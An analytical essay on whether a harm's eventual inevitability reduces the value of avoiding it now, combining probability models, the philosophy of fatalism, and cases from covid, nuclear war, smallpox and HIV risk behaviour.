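# Whether a risk's eventual unavoidability reduces the value of avoiding it now

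## The argument and the terms needed to test it

People sometimes decline to protect themselves against a harm because they expect it to reach them eventually. In January 2022, as the omicron variant of the coronavirus spread, the researcher Katja Grace described friends who reasoned this way about covid-19. They thought that they would catch it eventually and that its lasting effects were probably not that bad, so avoiding it now was not worth much. People reason similarly about death, war, nuclear weapons and human extinction. We can call this the inevitability argument: the inference from "this harm will happen to me or us eventually" to "avoiding it now is worth little or nothing".

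Grace's friends had some support from health officials. KFF Health News' *A Dire Forecast From Health Officials* (2022) collected that week's statements from Washington. Janet Woodcock, acting head of the US Food and Drug Administration, told senators that "most people are going to get covid". Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said omicron would "ultimately find just about everybody". Neither statement means that any particular person was certain to catch covid. Woodcock spoke of most people, and Fauci went on to say that vaccinated people would be exposed to the virus and that some of them, maybe a lot, would catch it. This matters because someone with a 70% chance of catching covid later has a 30% chance that an infection avoided now is avoided for good.

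The friends' other belief, that long covid (symptoms that persist for months after the infection) is mild, does separate work. If catching covid costs very little, then avoiding it gains very little, inevitable or not. Inevitability only makes a difference to the reasoning where the harm is serious, so that is the case worth testing. With the mildness left out, the argument runs:

1. The harm will come eventually.
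2. Therefore avoiding it now only postpones it.
3. Postponing it is worth little.
4. Therefore avoiding it now is worth little.

Someone can accept that the harm is coming and still reject the conclusion. The public health researcher Ashish Jha did so in MPR News' *Want to get omicron and just get it over with?* (2022), saying of infections that "they may be inevitable, but there's no reason to do it now". Jha expected treatments to improve, which would make a later infection less bad than an early one. So inevitability alone doesn't show that postponement is worth little. The later harm must also be about as bad as the present one, and the time in between must be worth little to the person who lives it.

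The word "only" in "only postpones it" also implies that a precaution taken today does not change the chance of the later harm, and that suffering the harm now would prevent it from happening later. The second assumption is true of harms that can happen only once, but not of car crashes. A driver who expects to crash some day could crash this afternoon and still crash again later.

### Four meanings of "unavoidable"

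The first question is what it means to say that the harm "will come". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death separates three ideas combined in the word "mortal": that a life will end, that it can end, and that it must end. Its example is a being that dies only because it ate a certain cactus, so its life did not have to end. Similarly, "I will get covid" can be a true prediction about someone who could have avoided it, and it may be true partly because that person has stopped trying. "Unavoidable" is a stronger claim than "will happen", and people use it in at least four ways.

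Some harms happen whatever anyone does. Everyone eventually dies, for example, though people's actions affect when. Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will be the same whatever one does, and people can hold that belief even about outcomes that depend on what they do.

Far more often, people call a harm unavoidable when avoiding it would take a large sacrifice. Most people could have greatly improved their odds of escaping covid in 2022 by living as hermits. "I'll get it eventually" then means something like "I won't do what it would take not to". But whether the sacrifice is too large depends on how much avoiding the infection is worth, which is the question at issue, so the inevitability argument used this way comes close to assuming its own conclusion. If the same person learned that the illness was ten times worse, they might well make the sacrifice, and the harm would become avoidable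 without any change in how the virus spreads.

A harm can also become nearly certain because exposures to it never stop, even if each one carries only a small chance of harm. An exposure is one occasion on which the harm might occur, such as one contact with an infected person. Many claims that nuclear war is inevitable are based on this idea.

Finally, people have to go through some harms to get something worth having. A patient who wants a decayed tooth repaired has to sit through the drilling. A step risk is a risk that people must take once to reach a better condition, so postponing it also postpones that condition.

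The argument depends on which meaning of "inevitable" is intended. If the harm will happen whatever anyone does, people can influence only its timing and size. If it is merely expensive to avoid, the decision depends on whether the benefit justifies the expense, and the word "inevitable" is irrelevant. A small chance that recurs is the hardest case to judge by intuition.

### Hazard rate, cumulative probability and waiting time

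In *Nuclear War*, a chapter from the 1980s, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman imagined a person who plays Russian roulette repeatedly. With one bullet in six chambers, each pull of the trigger has a one-in-six chance of killing the player. With one bullet in 600 chambers, the player can expect to live a hundred times as long, but at one game a day still has about a 5% chance of dying within the first month. Hellman wrote that the lower chance changes the time scale but not the inevitability. He thought civilisation was running the same kind of risk every day with its nuclear weapons, and that even halving the arsenals would not change the outcome.

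That may be right about the outcome, but a person deciding whether to add chambers would want to know the time scale. If halving the arsenals also halved the yearly chance of war, which is far from certain, it would double the average time before a war.

Separating three quantities helps test the argument. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the harm occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. The cumulative probability is the chance that it has occurred at least once by a given date. The expected waiting time is the average time until the harm first occurs.

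Suppose the hazard rate is a constant *p* per year. The chance of getting through one year unharmed is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the cumulative probability of harm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that the harm occurs is about 63%. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, a handout for students, gives the same figure and warns against multiplying 1% by 100 years, which would make the harm certain within the century. Multiplying works well enough when the total is small. For example, a chance of 1 in 10,000 each year comes to roughly 1% over a century.

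Let *W* be the expected waiting time, meaning the average number of years until the harm occurs. One year passes in any case. With probability 1 − *p*, the harm has not occurred by the end of that year, and because the hazard rate is constant, the person then faces the same average wait again. So *W* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*W*, which gives *W* = 1/*p*. At 1% a year the average wait is 100 years, and at 10% a year it is 10 years.

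| Chance per year | Average wait | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 years | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 100 years | 10% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 10% | 10 years | 65% | 99.997% | almost exactly 100% |

A 1% annual risk and a 10% annual risk are practically the same over a thousand years but very different over the first ten. Both can be described as "certain eventually", so a person with a few decades to live can learn almost nothing from that description about which risk they face.

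An average wait also doesn't guarantee safety for that long. Hellman points out in *Rethinking National Security* that a one-in-500 yearly risk of world war means an expected wait of 500 years, but also a chance of close to one in six that war occurs during the 80-year life of a child born today. (With compounding, the chance is a little under 15%, or nearer one in seven.) At 1% a year, half of all waits end within 69 years, but a minority of very long ones raise the average to 100. With a constant hazard rate, the event also doesn't become more likely as time passes without it, so someone who has gone fifty years unharmed at 1% a year still has an average wait of another hundred.

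All of this assumes that the hazard rate is constant, which is doubtful for anything involving human choices. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) objects to comparing nuclear war to a series of coin flips, because what happens in one flip can change the odds of the next. It argues that the chance of war was lower in 1963 precisely because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so high in 1962. It then cites a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and each later year's chance is 80% of the previous year's, the chances (1%, 0.8%, 0.64% and so on) add up to 1% ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5%, over all time.

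So a danger that never quite reaches zero is inevitable only if its yearly chances add up without limit. If people halved the risk every year, starting from 1%, some risk would remain in every future year, but the total would never exceed 2%. Garwin's sum is not evidence that the risk of nuclear war is actually falling by a fifth each year, and the article offers none. If the risk stopped falling at, say, 0.1% a year, eventual war would again be practically certain, with an average wait of about a thousand years from that point. Near-certainty can also take longer to arrive than people suppose. The Strategist puts the cumulative risk from a 1% chance per 40 years at 99% after 8,000 years, but compounding gives about 87%, and reaching 99% takes about 18,000 years.

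A subtler problem arises when nobody knows the hazard rate. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people who take an expert's 1% for the coming year and compound it over a century as if the rate were known. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The average for the coming year is 1%, but the chance over a century is about 43%, compared with 63% if the rate were known to be 1%. Over any period, the chance cannot exceed 50%. The long-run chance is lower because each year without a war is evidence that the risk is low. In the post's own example, which uses inputs its author considers fairly realistic, allowing for this evidence lowers the chance of nuclear war within a century from 76% to 57%. Someone who says "it's bound to happen" because of a guessed yearly rate is therefore usually claiming more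 than the guess supports.

### Value as a difference between two futures

The natural measure of the value of avoiding a harm is how much better the future would be if we avoided it than if we didn't. Probabilities and waiting times alone are not enough to determine this.

Many philosophers who write about death use a version of this test. According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls comparativism, an event is bad for a person to the extent that it makes their life as a whole go worse than it otherwise would have. The entry gives the example of a patient who has a cavity filled at the dentist today. Without the visit, the tooth would have decayed painfully for months until the patient sought treatment anyway. The patient gets treated either way, but the early visit spares them months of toothache. The comparison has to cover the whole of both lives to count this benefit.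 During the hour in the chair, the visit looks like a loss, since the patient could have been watching television.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord expresses the idea geometrically. He draws a curve whose height at each moment is the value humanity is achieving then, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. An action that changes the future produces a second curve, and the action's value is the area between the two. The method requires that value can be at least roughly added up and that each bit of it belongs to a particular time. Ord gives no extra weight to value because it comes sooner. The method works equally well for one person's life.

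The weak point of the inevitability argument is that two curves can end in the same place and still have a large area between them. For a harm that leaves its victim permanently unwell, the number of healthy years a person who is well now can expect to complete over the next fifty is the sum of the chances of avoiding the harm for one year, two years, and so on up to fifty. That sum is about 39 years at a hazard rate of 1% a year and about 9 years at 10%. The harm is eventually certain at either rate, but the lower rate gives about thirty more years of good health.

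By the same standard, the argument is sound when an equally bad harm would immediately replace the one prevented. In a well-known case from the philosophy of harm, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him. Compared with the future in which he has no heart attack, he loses only a millisecond of life. Critics count this result against the comparative account because, they say, the heart attack surely harmed him. They may be right, but the comparison still seems to give the correct value for preventing the heart attack alone, which is almost nothing because the cannonball was about to kill him anyway.

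LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises a more recent and more fundamental objection from a paper by Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student in philosophy there. He argues that in most ordinary cases of harm, too much about the alternative is unsettled for it to be either true or false that the victim would have been better off without the harm. This is a serious difficulty for defining harm after the fact. It seems less serious for someone choosing in advance, who can weigh the possible outcomes of each course by their chances without assuming there is one definite life they would otherwise have led.

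## Fatalism and predictions that bring themselves about

Weighing one future against another only makes sense if a person's choice affects which one happens. The idle argument, which Greek philosophers discussed more than two thousand years ago, seems to show that a person's choice never does.

Cicero set out the argument in *On Fate* (44 BCE), which The Logic Museum reproduces in Latin and English. A sick person is fated either to recover or not to recover, and whichever is fated will happen whether or not they call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Cicero remarks that anyone who accepted this would never do anything. He also points out that the argument doesn't need the word "fate", because it works just as well if it has always been true, or always been false, that the patient will recover.

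The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, but he replied that some events are fated only together with others. Socrates may be fated to die on a certain day whatever he does, but Laius can't be fated to have a son, Oedipus, whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must also be fated to have an opponent. In the same way, calling the doctor may be as fated as the recovery it leads to.

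The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism says this reply is exactly right, but leaves open whether fatalism might pose some other problem for deliberation. Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, preferred to argue that if earlier causes determine everything, nothing is in our power. This argument concerns free will and gives a sick person no reason to skip the doctor.

Chrysippus's distinction is useful even to people who don't believe in fate. "I'll get covid eventually" is more like the claim about Milo's match, though it sounds like the claim about the day of Socrates's death. People can't catch covid without contact with the virus, and how much contact they have depends partly on them.

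### Dummett's air raid

The philosopher Michael Dummett recalled that the idle argument was very popular in London during the bombing of the Second World War. People said that a bomb either had their number on it or didn't. Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, imagines a siren sounding and someone setting off for the shelter. A fatalist stops them and argues:

1. Either a bomb will kill you in this raid or none will.
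2. If one will, it will kill you whatever precautions you take.
3. So if one will, any precautions you take will be ineffective.
4. If none will, you will survive whatever precautions you neglect.
5. So if none will, any precautions you take will be superfluous.
6. Either way, precautions are pointless.

The obvious objection is that "a bomb will kill me" doesn't imply "a bomb would kill me even if I took shelter". Someone who stays in bed and dies there might well have lived in the shelter. This defeats the argument when its "if" statements are about what would happen if the person acted differently.

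Dummett is more generous to the fatalist. He allows a weak sense of "if", in which "you will survive even if you stay in bed" follows from "you will survive". He also accepts that if a bomb is going to kill you, any precautions you take will be ineffective, since precautions that someone takes before dying in the raid clearly didn't save them. (For someone who takes none, this leaves open whether the shelter would have worked.)

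He thinks the mistake is in the half of the argument about surviving. Suppose you are about to go to the shelter, and it will save your life. In the weak sense of "if", it is true that you will survive if you stay in bed, because you will survive. But in that sense it can also be true that you will die if you stay in bed, because you aren't going to stay in bed. The two statements are compatible, so the fatalist can't use one to rule out the other. Precautions work when you will live if you take them and die if you don't. To conclude that they don't work, the fatalist needs a stronger sense of "if" than the one the argument started with.

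Philosophers still disagree about this diagnosis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not at all clear where the version without "fated" goes wrong, even though Chrysippus's reply seems to show that it does. Stalnaker (1975), in *Indicative Conditionals*, thought that Dummett was roughly correct but hadn't explained why anyone finds the argument convincing. On his account, each half of the argument is reasonable by itself. Someone who somehow knew that a bomb would kill them tonight, and hadn't yet decided whether to take shelter, would be right not to bother, and so would someone who knew they would survive. The mistake is to draw the same conclusion for someone who knows neither.

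A puzzle about cats in Bledin's *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals* makes the same kind of mistake easier to see. Rose has two orange cats and a grey one, and Pearl has two grey cats and an orange one. One of the six cats is missing, and each is equally likely to be the missing one. The missing cat is probably orange if it is Rose's and probably grey if it is Pearl's. So whichever of them lost a cat, the two colours are not equally likely. But nobody knows whose cat is missing, and three of the six are orange, so the two colours are equally likely.

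Bledin also assigns probabilities and values to the air raid. A large bomb, a small bomb and no bomb are equally likely. The large bomb kills you even if you go to the shelter, and the small one kills you only if you stay where you are. Living is worth 100 points, dying is worth −100, and going to the shelter subtracts 1 point.

| | Large bomb | Small bomb | No bomb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
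| Go to the shelter | −101 | 99 | 99 | about 32 |
| Stay put | −100 | −100 | 100 | about −33 |

Whether you live or die, staying put is better by one point because you didn't have to interrupt your supper. But going to the shelter raises your chance of living from one in three to two in three, which is worth far more than the supper. An option that is better in every case is the right choice only if choosing it doesn't affect which case you end up in. Charlow (2022), in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, calls reasoning that ignores this a "spurious dominance argument".

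### An argument that is available every day

Few people who use the inevitability argument are fatalists in this sense. Grace's friends presumably knew that people who avoid parties tend to catch covid later than people who go to them, but they doubted that the delay mattered much. Neither Chrysippus nor Dummett refutes this claim about the value of delay, and it may be true for some harms.

Oddly, though, this reasoning applies equally well at any time. Someone who stops taking care in January because they will catch the illness eventually can reason the same way in February and in every month after that. As long as their situation stays the same, the reasoning never gives them a reason to start being careful. Anyone who accepts it therefore gives up precautions immediately and for good, which brings their eventual illness much closer.

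Suppose a careful person has a 10% chance of the harm each year and a careless person has a 50% chance. The average wait is ten years for the careful person and two for the careless one. Someone who stops being careful because the harm is ten years away on average therefore shortens the average wait by eight years, and when the harm arrives, it will look like proof that they were right.

Someone who thinks the date of an unavoidable harm doesn't matter can consistently accept the harm today, and in January 2022 some people did want to get omicron over with. But someone who would turn down the chance to catch it today must think either that the date matters or that they might never catch it.

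The expectation of giving up later also makes care today look less valuable than it could be. With the same figures, and the formula for waiting times used earlier, one careless year followed by a careful life gives an average wait of 1 + 0.5 × 10, or six years. Staying careful throughout gives ten, so the careless year costs four years of health. Now take someone who expects to be careless from next year on. If they are careful this year, their average wait is 1 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8 years. If they aren't, it is two. The same year of care now gains them only 0.8 years, a fifth as much, because they expect to waste most of what it protects. Their low opinion of precautions is accurate, given what they expect of themselves. (Economists use the term rational fatalism for a related pattern, in which people take fewer precautions because other exposures seem nearly certain to harm them anyway.)

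### When the chance depends on what other people believe

Unlike opinions about a dice roll, opinions about an infection can affect the outcome, because they affect how people behave and therefore how far the infection spreads.

Grace made this point against her friends in *Long covid probably worth avoiding some considerations* (2022), using the example of hand-washing. When the idea of germs was new, the few people trying to avoid them would have found it annoying, and might have resigned themselves to catching everything. Once almost everyone washed their hands, avoiding germs took very little effort. She expected that if the worst fears about covid's lasting effects proved correct, more people would similarly refuse to take the risk, and a low-risk life would become easier.

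A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each case of an infection leads to 1.5 more. An initial 100 cases then lead to 150 in the first round, 225 in the second and about 5,800 in the tenth. If everyone cuts their contacts by a fraction *c*, and infections fall in proportion, each case leads to 1.5 × (1 − *c*) more, which is below 1 whenever *c* is more than a third. A cut of 30% isn't enough, because each case still leads to 1.05 others and the numbers keep growing. With a cut of 40%, each case leads to 0.9 others, so the rounds shrink from 100 to 90 to 81, and the total, including the initial 100, is 100 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 1,000 cases.

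Suppose this infection reaches a city of a million people. If nobody acts, it becomes permanent there, and someone living normally has an even chance of catching it each year. One person who cuts their contacts by 40% while everyone else carries on lowers their yearly chance to about 34%, but still has about a 98% chance of catching it within ten years. If everyone makes the same cut while there are only 100 cases, and nobody brings the infection back in, about one resident in a thousand ever catches it. So "I'll get it whatever I do" can be very nearly true of each resident even though "we'll all get it whatever we do" is false.

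The residents do have to keep going for months. At 0.9 new infections per case, it takes 44 rounds to get from 100 cases to fewer than one, which is about seven months if a round lasts five days. Grace thought that covid would die out in a month if everyone believed it was bad enough, though possibly with terrible economic effects. In this model, ending the outbreak in a month takes a cut of about 70%, even starting from 100 cases. There were millions of cases in January 2022, so her estimate of a month looks optimistic.

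If everyone in the city expects the infection to become permanent, few of them will bother to cut their contacts, and it will become permanent. Something similar can happen with war, as in 1914, when some European leaders believed one was coming anyway. A hopeful prediction is much less self-fulfilling. A resident who is confident that the others will end the outbreak has little selfish reason to stay at home, and if enough people notice this, the outbreak starts growing again. Grace wondered whether people are psychologically incapable of keeping up slightly more caution than it takes to hold infections steady. If so, that would help explain why each infection can keep leading to about one new one for a long time, with people relaxing when numbers fall and getting scared when they rise. Optimism alone probably won't fix this. Hand-washing lasts because it became a habit that takes almost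 no effort, so people keep doing it whatever they currently expect to happen.

One person still has little power over the total. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Long Long Covid Post*, replied to Grace that additional precautions, even extreme ones, did not have all that high a chance of preventing a case. He thought the burden of prevention was a bigger threat than long covid. He may well have been right about the chances for an individual deciding alone in 2022. In the model city, one resident's sacrifice lowers the average number of contacts by less than a millionth.

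The benefit of one person's caution depends a lot on what everyone else is doing. If each case leads to 0.9 others, a resident who avoids infection also spares nine other people on average (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on). If the infection is already permanent in the population, most of those nine will soon catch it from somebody else, so they mainly gain a delay. An individual's caution therefore does the most good when many other people are cautious too, which is also when that person is in the least danger.

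### Smallpox

People once had much better reason to think smallpox was inevitable than Grace's friends had to think covid was. The World Health Organization (WHO) believes the disease existed for at least 3,000 years. It killed about 30% of the people who caught it, according to *Conspiracy theories, science denial, and smallpox*, and from the seventeenth century onwards it killed around 400,000 people a year in Europe, mainly children. Historians have argued that many parents in English towns in the late eighteenth century saw it as an inevitable part of childhood, and that this is one reason few of them had their children inoculated.

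Inoculation meant deliberately infecting a healthy person through the skin with material from a mild case. It killed 1–2% of recipients. So parents who were right that their child would catch smallpox would still have been wrong to conclude that nothing could be done, because how the child caught it greatly affected the chance of survival. Behaviour also affected how much smallpox there was. *The geography of smallpox in England before vaccination* attributes large differences between the north and south of the country to local habits of isolating the sick and inoculating the healthy, which reduced the spread without any vaccine.

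Edward Jenner created the vaccine in 1796, but smallpox was still common more than 150 years later. Teaching slides from the University of Pittsburgh give figures of about 50 million cases a year in the early 1950s, and 15 million cases and two million deaths in 1967. Origins, a history magazine, estimates that the disease killed as many as 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967 WHO began an intensified eradication campaign. Health workers combined mass vaccination with isolating patients, tracing their contacts and vaccinating the people around each case. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, in Somalia in October 1977 (National Library of Medicine, *Smallpox*). WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, though laboratories still keep samples of the virus.

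Smallpox had infected people for at least 3,000 years, but it went from about 15 million cases a year to none in roughly a decade. A London parent in 1780 who said "my child will probably catch it" may have been right, and no change of attitude at the time could have ended smallpox worldwide. But it was false that children would always catch it, and the disease's long history was poor evidence that they would. The campaign depended on an organisation that could find each outbreak and surround it with immune people, not on persuading everyone in the world to be careful at the same moment.

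This is unlikely to work for most diseases. Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated, and it was unusually easy to eradicate. The History channel's *Smallpox officially declared eradicated* explains that smallpox lived only in humans and that its symptoms appeared quickly, so health workers could find and isolate outbreaks. Covid would be harder to eradicate because it also infects animals and because people can pass it on before they feel ill.

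Some harms, such as earthquakes, can't be prevented even if everyone agrees to try. The residents of a city can still build stronger houses, and those who expect an earthquake have more reason to do so.

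## Harms that happen once and harms that repeat

The value of avoiding an exposure depends heavily on the extent to which harm now would replace harm later. An earthquake this year doesn't protect a city from another in ten years, but a person can catch an incurable infection only once.

### The value of avoiding one exposure

Suppose someone is deciding whether to go to a party where they might catch an illness. Six quantities matter:

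- *p* is the chance that the party makes them ill.
- *H*₁ is how bad the illness would be now.
- *Q* is the chance that they fall ill later if they escape now.
- *H*₂ is how bad that later illness would be.
- *d* is the weight they give to later harm. If *d* is 1, a day of illness counts the same whenever it comes.
- *c* is the share of the later expected harm that falling ill now would cancel.

If they stay at home, they still face a later expected harm of *Q·d·H*₂. If they go to the party and stay well, they face the same later harm. If they go and fall ill, they suffer *H*₁ now, plus whatever part of the later harm the illness didn't cancel, which is (1 − *c*)·*Q·d·H*₂. The total expected harm from going is therefore

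*p*[*H*₁ + (1 − *c*)·*Q·d·H*₂] + (1 − *p*)·*Q·d·H*₂.

Subtracting the *Q·d·H*₂ that they face in any case leaves the value of avoiding the party:

*p*(*H*₁ − *c·Q·d·H*₂).

The term *c·Q·d·H*₂ is the offset, the part of the later expected harm that suffering the harm now would cancel. The formula assumes that skipping this party doesn't change the person's later exposures. It leaves out the fun they would miss, which they have to weigh against the result.

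For example, suppose a party has a 10% chance of causing an illness that lasts ten days, whenever it occurs. Someone who doesn't catch it now has a 90% chance of catching it later, and catching it now would halve the later expected harm. With *d* at 1, the offset is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × 10, or 4.5 days. Avoiding the party is worth 0.1 × (10 − 4.5), or 0.55 days. Without the later risk, it would be worth 0.1 × 10, or one day. So a 90% chance of catching the illness later reduces the value of avoiding the party by 45%.

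Making the later illness certain lowers the value of avoiding the party only slightly, from 0.55 days to 0.5. Changing *c* matters much more. If catching the illness now ruled out catching it later, avoiding the party would be worth only 0.1 days. The table gives the share of the value that remains when the later harm is as bad as the present one and its date makes no difference.

| Share of later harm cancelled (*c*) | Later chance 50% | Later chance 90% | Later chance 100% |
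|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Half of it | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| None of it | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Avoidance is worth nothing only if the offset equals *H*₁. "It will happen anyway" only establishes that *Q* is 1. The conclusion that avoidance is worthless also depends on claims about the other quantities, and small errors in these claims compound. If *c*, *Q* and *d* are all 0.9 and the later harm is 90% as bad as the present one, the offset is 0.9⁴, or about 66% of *H*₁, so avoidance keeps about a third of its value.

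The share cancelled can be negative, meaning that the later risk makes avoiding the harm now more valuable. For example, if a first knee injury makes a second one more likely, avoiding the first also reduces the risk of the second.

The offset can also be larger than *H*₁, in which case a person does better to suffer the harm now. Heinsalu argued in *Infection arbitrage* (April 2020) that this was true of covid under most assumptions consistent with the data. In his model, catching the disease early prevents catching it at the peak of the epidemic, when hospitals have run out of room. If catching it on purpose is easy and costs little, doing so is worthwhile when the chance of infection at the peak, multiplied by the loss from being infected then, exceeds the loss from being infected early. This is the formula above with *c* equal to 1 and *d* absorbed into the later loss.

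Heinsalu estimated that an infected person had a 2.3% chance of dying early in the epidemic and between 4.6% and 29.8% at the peak, which made the later infection 2 to 13 times as bad. He put the chance of infection at the peak at 40% or more. At 40%, early infection is the better choice if the later one is more than 2.5 times as bad, as it is over most of his range. But at the bottom of the range, the expected later loss is only 0.4 × 2, or 80% of the early loss, so avoiding early infection still reduced the expected harm. The top of the range assumes that without hospital care every severe case becomes critical and nearly all of those patients die. The calculation also leaves out a third period in which a vaccine arrives, though Heinsalu says that people have a reason to wait while information is poor. If many people chose early infection, their cases would fill the hospitals.

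### One party out of twenty-one

The inevitability argument comes closest to being right when a harm can happen only once and delaying it has no value. Then *c* and *d* are both 1, the two harms are equal, and the formula reduces to *p·H*(1 − *Q*). Avoiding an exposure is therefore worth its full value multiplied by the chance of escaping harm from all the others. If harm from the others is certain, avoiding this one gains the person nothing.

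Suppose the person will go to twenty other parties, each with a 10% chance of giving them the illness. Their chance of escaping it at all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If today's party were the only one, avoiding it would be worth a full day of illness. With twenty others to come, avoiding it is worth about 12% of a day, or three hours. The party is worth attending for anyone who would put up with three extra hours of illness to go. If Grace's friends were in this position, they were right that avoiding covid on any one occasion gained them little.

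It would be a mistake to apply the same reasoning to all twenty-one parties, though. Suppose that missing a party is as bad as 0.3 days of illness. Considered separately, no party is worth missing, because missing one while going to the other twenty prevents only 0.12 expected days of illness. Someone who reasons this way each time goes to all twenty-one and has an 89% chance of a ten-day illness, for an expected loss of 8.9 days. Someone who misses them all loses the equivalent of 6.3 days (21 × 0.3). Missing every party is therefore better than going to every party, even though missing just one isn't worthwhile.

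This happens because each party missed raises the value of missing the next. Missing the first gains about three hours, and missing the last, when no other risk remains, gains a whole day. Partial avoidance therefore works poorly against a one-time harm. In the example, the best plan is to go to no parties, and the worst is to miss nine and go to the other twelve, for an expected loss of about 9.9 days. If the person can't control the other twenty exposures, three hours is the correct value. If they are also choices, the person should compare whole plans rather than single parties.

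For a fully repeatable harm, such as a car crash that leaves no lasting damage, *c* is zero, so there is no offset and avoiding an exposure is worth *p·H*₁ whatever happens later. A driver who is certain to crash again some day has as much reason to avoid a crash this afternoon as a driver who isn't. Likewise, if the party illness gave no immunity, avoiding each party would be worth a full day, and avoiding all twenty-one would be worth twenty-one days.

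A harm repeats only if the damage can happen again, not just the event that causes it. Someone with HIV can be exposed to the virus again, but most of the harm is already done. But a person can break the same arm twice, and the second break hurts as much as the first. Many harms fall in between, including covid, which people can catch more than once.

### Rational fatalism

The value of avoiding one exposure depends on the chance of having escaped harm from all the earlier exposures as well as the chance of escaping it from later ones. For example, people can carry HIV for years without knowing it, and someone who is already infected gains little for their own health by avoiding another exposure.

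A more dangerous disease can make people less careful. Kremer (1996), in *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS*, argued that a higher risk of HIV gives less sexually active people a reason to cut down, but may make highly active people fatalistic, so that they cut down only slightly or even become more active. If the more active people cut down by a smaller proportion, they make up a larger share of available partners, which makes finding a partner riskier for everyone. This feedback could leave otherwise similar societies with permanently different levels of infection. Kremer thought that early public health efforts might help a society reach one of the lower levels.

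O'Donoghue and Rabin (2001), in *Risky Behavior among Youths*, model an individual who chooses how many times to do something enjoyable that carries the same risk each time. The total risk rises quickly at first, then levels off as it approaches certainty. As with the parties, the best choice can be either not to do it at all or to do it a great deal. If the person won't give it up altogether, learning that it is more dangerous than they thought can lead them to do it a lot instead of a little, because the harm now seems more or less unavoidable and they might as well enjoy themselves.

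They named two conditions for this reaction. The total risk must not be negligible, counting as much of the activity as the person might plausibly do, and the harm must be all or nothing, so that a second occurrence is impossible or adds little. They said they had no strong sense of how often real risks are high enough to meet the first condition.

Suppose someone has four exposures they can't avoid and is considering a fifth. The fifth makes a difference only if the other four don't cause the harm.

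| Risk per exposure | Chance of escaping the other four | Risk added by the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 41% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 6% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |

Avoiding the fifth exposure becomes more valuable as the risk per exposure rises to 20%. Above 20%, it becomes less valuable, because the chance of having escaped harm until then falls proportionally faster than the danger of the fifth exposure rises.

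The economist Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, calculated this tipping point for HIV. He treated the number of sex acts as a continuous quantity, so that with *n* acts and a risk *x* per act, the perceived chance of infection is 1 − (1 − *x*)*ⁿ*. Slightly more activity then adds risk at the rate −ln(1 − *x*)·(1 − *x*)*ⁿ*. That rate stops rising with *x* when 1 + *n*·ln(1 − *x*) is zero, which gives

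*x* = 1 − exp(−1/*n*).

The tipping point is a risk of 63% per act when one act is unavoidable and 22% when four are. (Counting only whole acts, as in the table, gives 1/(*n* + 1), or 50% and 20%.) At the tipping point, the total risk from the unavoidable acts is about 63% for any *n*, so people should start to respond fatalistically when they think the acts they can't avoid give them about that chance of infection.

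Rational fatalism requires a high risk, though not certainty. The true risk of catching HIV from an infected partner is about 1 in 1,000 per sex act, so the tipping point comes after about 1,000 acts. Couples in the medical study that Kerwin used typically had sex about 100 times a year, so reaching that point would take them about ten years.

Under the model, frightening people about how severe a disease is should also work better than frightening them about how easily they will catch it. Doubling the severity doubles the value of every precaution. Doubling the risk per exposure would do the same, but it also lowers the chance of escaping infection from the other exposures, which offsets some or all of the gain. O'Donoghue and Rabin warned that exaggerating the dangers of marijuana might lead young users to think their lives were already half ruined, and so to underestimate the additional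 harm of cocaine.

### Telling Malawian villagers the true risk of HIV

If some people are fatalistic because they overestimate the risk, telling them it is lower should make them more careful. Kerwin tested this in the Zomba district of southern Malawi from August to December 2012. He chose 70 villages at random and assigned half to receive information about the risk. Interviewers surveyed 1,503 sexually active adults aged 18 to 49 and reached 1,292 of them again one to four months later.

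At the end of the first interview, people in the 35 treatment villages heard that someone who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10% chance of catching HIV in a year. Most had thought the risk was far higher. The median person overstated the risk of a single act by a factor of nearly a thousand, believing that one act with an infected partner was almost certain to infect them. A school textbook in use at the time described a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex.

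The information considerably lowered people's estimates of the risk. At the second interview, people in the villages without it put the risk of infection from one unprotected act with an infected partner at 74% on average. In the treatment villages, the average estimate was 37 percentage points lower.

On average, the people who learned that sex was safer than they had thought had about 11% more sex acts in the previous week. Kerwin also divided everyone into ten groups by how risky they originally thought unprotected sex with a random attractive local person was. Activity rose by an average of 15% in the nine groups with lower risk beliefs, but fell by 49%, or about 0.8 acts a week, in the group with the highest. Such a large fall would be very unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.001).

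Other results support the fatalism explanation. Within the most fearful tenth, the reduction was larger among people who had been more sexually active before the experiment and so had more past exposures to worry about. The information also made this group about 25 percentage points more likely to report having an HIV test. People who are sure they are infected have little reason to take a test, so testing may have risen because the information made them less sure.

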